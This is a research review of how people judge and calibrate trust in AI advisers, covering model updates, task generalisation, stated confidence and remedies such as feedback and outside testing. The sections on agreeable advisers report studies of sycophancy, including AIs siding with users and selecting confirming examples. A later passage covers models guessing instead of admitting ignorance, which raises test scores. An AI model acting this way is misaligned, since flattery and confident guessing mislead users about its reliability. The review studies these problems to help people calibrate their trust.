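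The value of the old record depends on how similar the models are, which users generally don't know. Suppose a new model arrives after every 30 checks and the user, reasonably, halves the weight of the old record each time. The record is then never worth more than 60 checks, however long the user continues. That is too few to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%, let alone 99% from 98%.

The volatility experiments showed that people can learn faster when conditions are changing, but participants inferred the change from a run of surprising results. A very accurate adviser produces few surprises. If a model's accuracy fell unannounced from 99% to 98%, a user would need to check about 770 answers on average to reach 20-to-1 odds that it had fallen.

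New models are usually better overall, so users who judge one by the previous model's record will often underrate it. But a model can improve on average and still get worse at one user's task, or behave differently. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

An AI adviser's reliability depends on its instructions as well as on the underlying model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four different sets of instructions. Each version answered 53–54% of ordinary test questions correctly. On a different set of questions, whose scores are not comparable with these, a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong or alternative answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the version told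 to agree with the user. An app developer can therefore change how reliable the adviser is by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model.

Changes in AI advisers are easier to detect than changes in human advisers, who rarely announce that their judgement has changed. Companies give models names and release dates, so a user can find out when a model has been replaced and immediately give the old model's record less weight. Whether people do this is unknown, and none of the experiments here told participants that a new model had taken over.

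### Predicting success from one task to the next

A user can't test an AI on everything, so most trust in it is generalised from the answers the user has seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisation. Each person first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions covered 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic puzzles.

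For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn. The model predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can be worse in use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and every answer will be right. With the second model, the user might well assume that because it can do multivariable calculus, it can also do single-variable calculus. If that user divides questions equally between the three subjects, a third of the second model's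 answers will be wrong.

Their evidence that this happened with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, and lowest for users who required 99%. But at the 99% level, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using a fitted model in place of people, so differences that small could easily be noise. The models are also long out of date.

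In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) identify one assumption behind people's generalisations about AI, that tasks hard for people will also be hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, and whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Other participants, who were paid for accuracy, still predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on the problems people found harder.

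A longer experiment tested whether experience corrects this. Participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy, giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% if the AI got everything.

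Half the participants worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The others worked with a "black box" described in neutral terms. After the 60 choices, 34% of the first group and 15% of the second handed every problem to the AI (p = 0.016), while 55% of the first group and 73% of the second chose the best policy (p = 0.046). Making the AI seem less human apparently helped people notice that its abilities were unlike theirs. However, the groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the researchers had selected the problems to make over-reliance likely.

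Dreyfuss and Raux found the opposite mistake in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. Some misunderstandings were ones a person might make, and others were bizarre. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw the humanlike errors and 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

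A bizarre error would be a reasonable warning sign in a human adviser. But Dewey was mostly accurate, so treating its bizarre errors the same way led people to reject a useful adviser. Current models surely no longer make these particular errors. The assumption that AI abilities resemble human ones may have lasted longer, because it came from the users and not the models, but there is little recent evidence on this.

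Even when people learn what an AI can do, they start with very different expectations of it. Biswas and colleagues found that people's first estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

### Advisers that agree too readily

People who get no feedback can still use an adviser's agreement with them to judge its accuracy, but only if its errors are reasonably independent of theirs. An AI that leans towards its user's opinions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, breaks this condition, so its agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the user supposes.

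*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how an AI can mislead users even if everything it tells them is true. The AI picks examples that fit the user's current theory instead of representative ones. A rational user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more confident in the theory without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people trying to find a hidden number rule did better with randomly chosen sequences, which sometimes contradicted their guesses, than with sequences supplied by a sycophantic AI.

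In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence on whether sycophancy also makes people trust the adviser more. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people on conflicts with friends, relatives and others. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The AI treated some participants' behaviour as justified and that of the others as unjustified.

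Participants whose AI took their side rated its competence and reliability about 8% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. In another of the experiments, participants who were told the reply came from a person rated it more highly than those told it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the reply swayed them.

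The experiments compare approval with disapproval rather than flattery with accuracy. No version of the AI was neutral, and in the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault. The results show that people trust an AI more when it sides with them, but not how much trust an honest adviser would lose, since an honest adviser would sometimes side with the user too.

Naveed and Fain came closer to testing honest advice by having two hundred people discuss policy questions, such as the four-day week, with the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people gave the version told to put accuracy first an average of 3.73 for trust, and the version with no special instructions 4.26. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not raise its ratings, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable.

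The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions but trust in discussions of opinion, which had no right answers, so the results don't show that these people trusted the less accurate adviser more because it was less accurate. The more accurate version's tone may also have lowered their trust in it. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

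People may also come to rely more on an agreeable AI for reasons that have little to do with how reliable they think it is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. After three weeks with the sycophantic AI, participants were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

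In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots for sycophancy and trustworthiness, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (correlations of −0.08 and −0.11). People put less trust in chatbots that seemed obsequious (−0.26 and −0.34) and more in those that seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust.

The two sets of results are consistent if people discount flattery when they recognise it. Cheng and colleagues note that participants often called the sycophantic AI objective, fair or honest, so many apparently did not recognise the flattery. This explanation is a guess, because the scale measured correlations and the other experiments did not measure whether people noticed. It seems fairly safe to conclude that agreement can raise trust modestly and that the effect depends on how the AI expresses agreement.

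### What users take an answer's confidence to be

A language model produces its answer by assigning probabilities to possible words, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how sure the model is. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence users miss as a result, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

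In one study, researchers gave AI models multiple-choice and trivia questions, recorded the probability the models assigned to each answer, and had them write explanations. The 301 participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. With the models' normal explanations, participants overestimated this chance. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

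The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A person who expects an AI to be mostly right would overestimate it badly on these questions, and the overestimate was probably smaller in ordinary use. The selection is harder to use as an explanation for the effect of length, since it applied to both short and long explanations.

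Models that guess instead of answering "I don't know" make the problem worse, and accuracy scores don't show this. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 80 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 20, while the second guesses and gets two of them right. The second scores higher, 82 to 80, but gives 18 wrong answers where the first gives none. If those wrong answers are written in the same tone as the rest, the user can't tell which they are. Calibrated trust therefore depends on how often a model guesses as well as how often it is right.

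### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people the correct answers is the best-supported way to calibrate their trust in AI advisers. Feedback allowed people to tell good AI advisers from bad ones in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and it also let people correct for an overconfident AI. In the overconfident condition of Li and Steyvers' experiment, participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. This feedback is available for some uses, such as computer code that either runs or fails, but for much medical, legal or personal advice, the result arrives late or never.

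Matching an AI's wording to its confidence also helps. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations in language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People need no feedback or track record for this to work, which is a large advantage when models change often. But the wording is only as reliable as the internal probabilities, so a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability will also word it confidently.

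Publishing an AI's accuracy by task may help, but the evidence is indirect. Biswas and colleagues recommend it after finding that people carry beliefs from one task to the next. They suggest displays such as a count of the factual answers the user has verified in the current session, but they did not test any. In the nearest test, Zonca and colleagues' second experiment with moving dots, figures for an artificial adviser's accuracy made little difference to how people used its advice. Published figures might work better when users are deciding whether to consult an AI about a kind of task at all, since they then have no answer of their own to defend, but this is an inference.

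Correcting errors in public is another possibility. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI caught the mistake, either because the adviser consulted it or because it was monitoring the conversation. In others, the adviser had no AI and fixed the mistake alone. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

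The mistake reduced trust in the human adviser, but catching it did not raise trust in the AI. With six conditions and about 26 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate gain, and each participant saw only one interaction. The AI also corrected somebody else, so the study does not show how people react when an AI openly corrects itself. That reaction could affect how accurately they judge the AI. Suppose an AI's first drafts are right 80% of the time and a second check fixes three-quarters of the errors before the user acts. The final answers are then right 95% of the time, but a user who counts every visible correction as a failure will put the figure at 80%.

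### Users' own experience or outside tests

One argument for leaving calibration to users is that they know their own questions, while a published score is an average over other people's. People also learn quickly under good conditions, as Li and Steyvers' participants did in 50 trials lasting about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers point out that if users can correct for a badly calibrated AI, developers need not sacrifice other qualities, such as accuracy, to make its confidence exact.

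Those conditions are rare, though, and the AI in that experiment never changed.

Outside testers can measure a model's accuracy more precisely than individuals can. With 5,000 checked questions, a tester could expect odds of several million to one that a model is right 99% of the time rather than 98%. Testers can also repeat the test for each new model before most people have used it, and look for faults that users tend to like, such as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to reduce sycophancy because it makes people come back, and they propose that regulators require tests for it before release.

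But testers can easily test the wrong thing. Naveed and Fain's four versions of one model would all have scored 53–54% on a standard test, although they behaved very differently when a user argued with them. A useful test has to resemble the way people use the system, including how users persist when they are wrong.

It makes sense to base an initial belief about an AI's accuracy on outside results, then correct it with personal checks. Suppose a published test puts an AI at 95% on legal questions, and a lawyer decides that this is worth about 20 checked answers of their own. The lawyer's starting belief is Beta(19, 1). If the AI then gets only six of the lawyer's first ten questions right, the belief becomes Beta(25, 5), with a mean of 0.83. A lawyer who started from a flat belief, without the published figure, would estimate 0.58 from the same ten answers. One who treated the test as worth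 200 answers would still estimate 0.93.

The hard part is deciding how many answers the test should count for, which depends on how closely its questions resemble the lawyer's. Testers could help by publishing separate results for narrow kinds of task, so that users need to generalise less. None of these experiments tested whether people can combine a published figure with their own experience in anything like this way.
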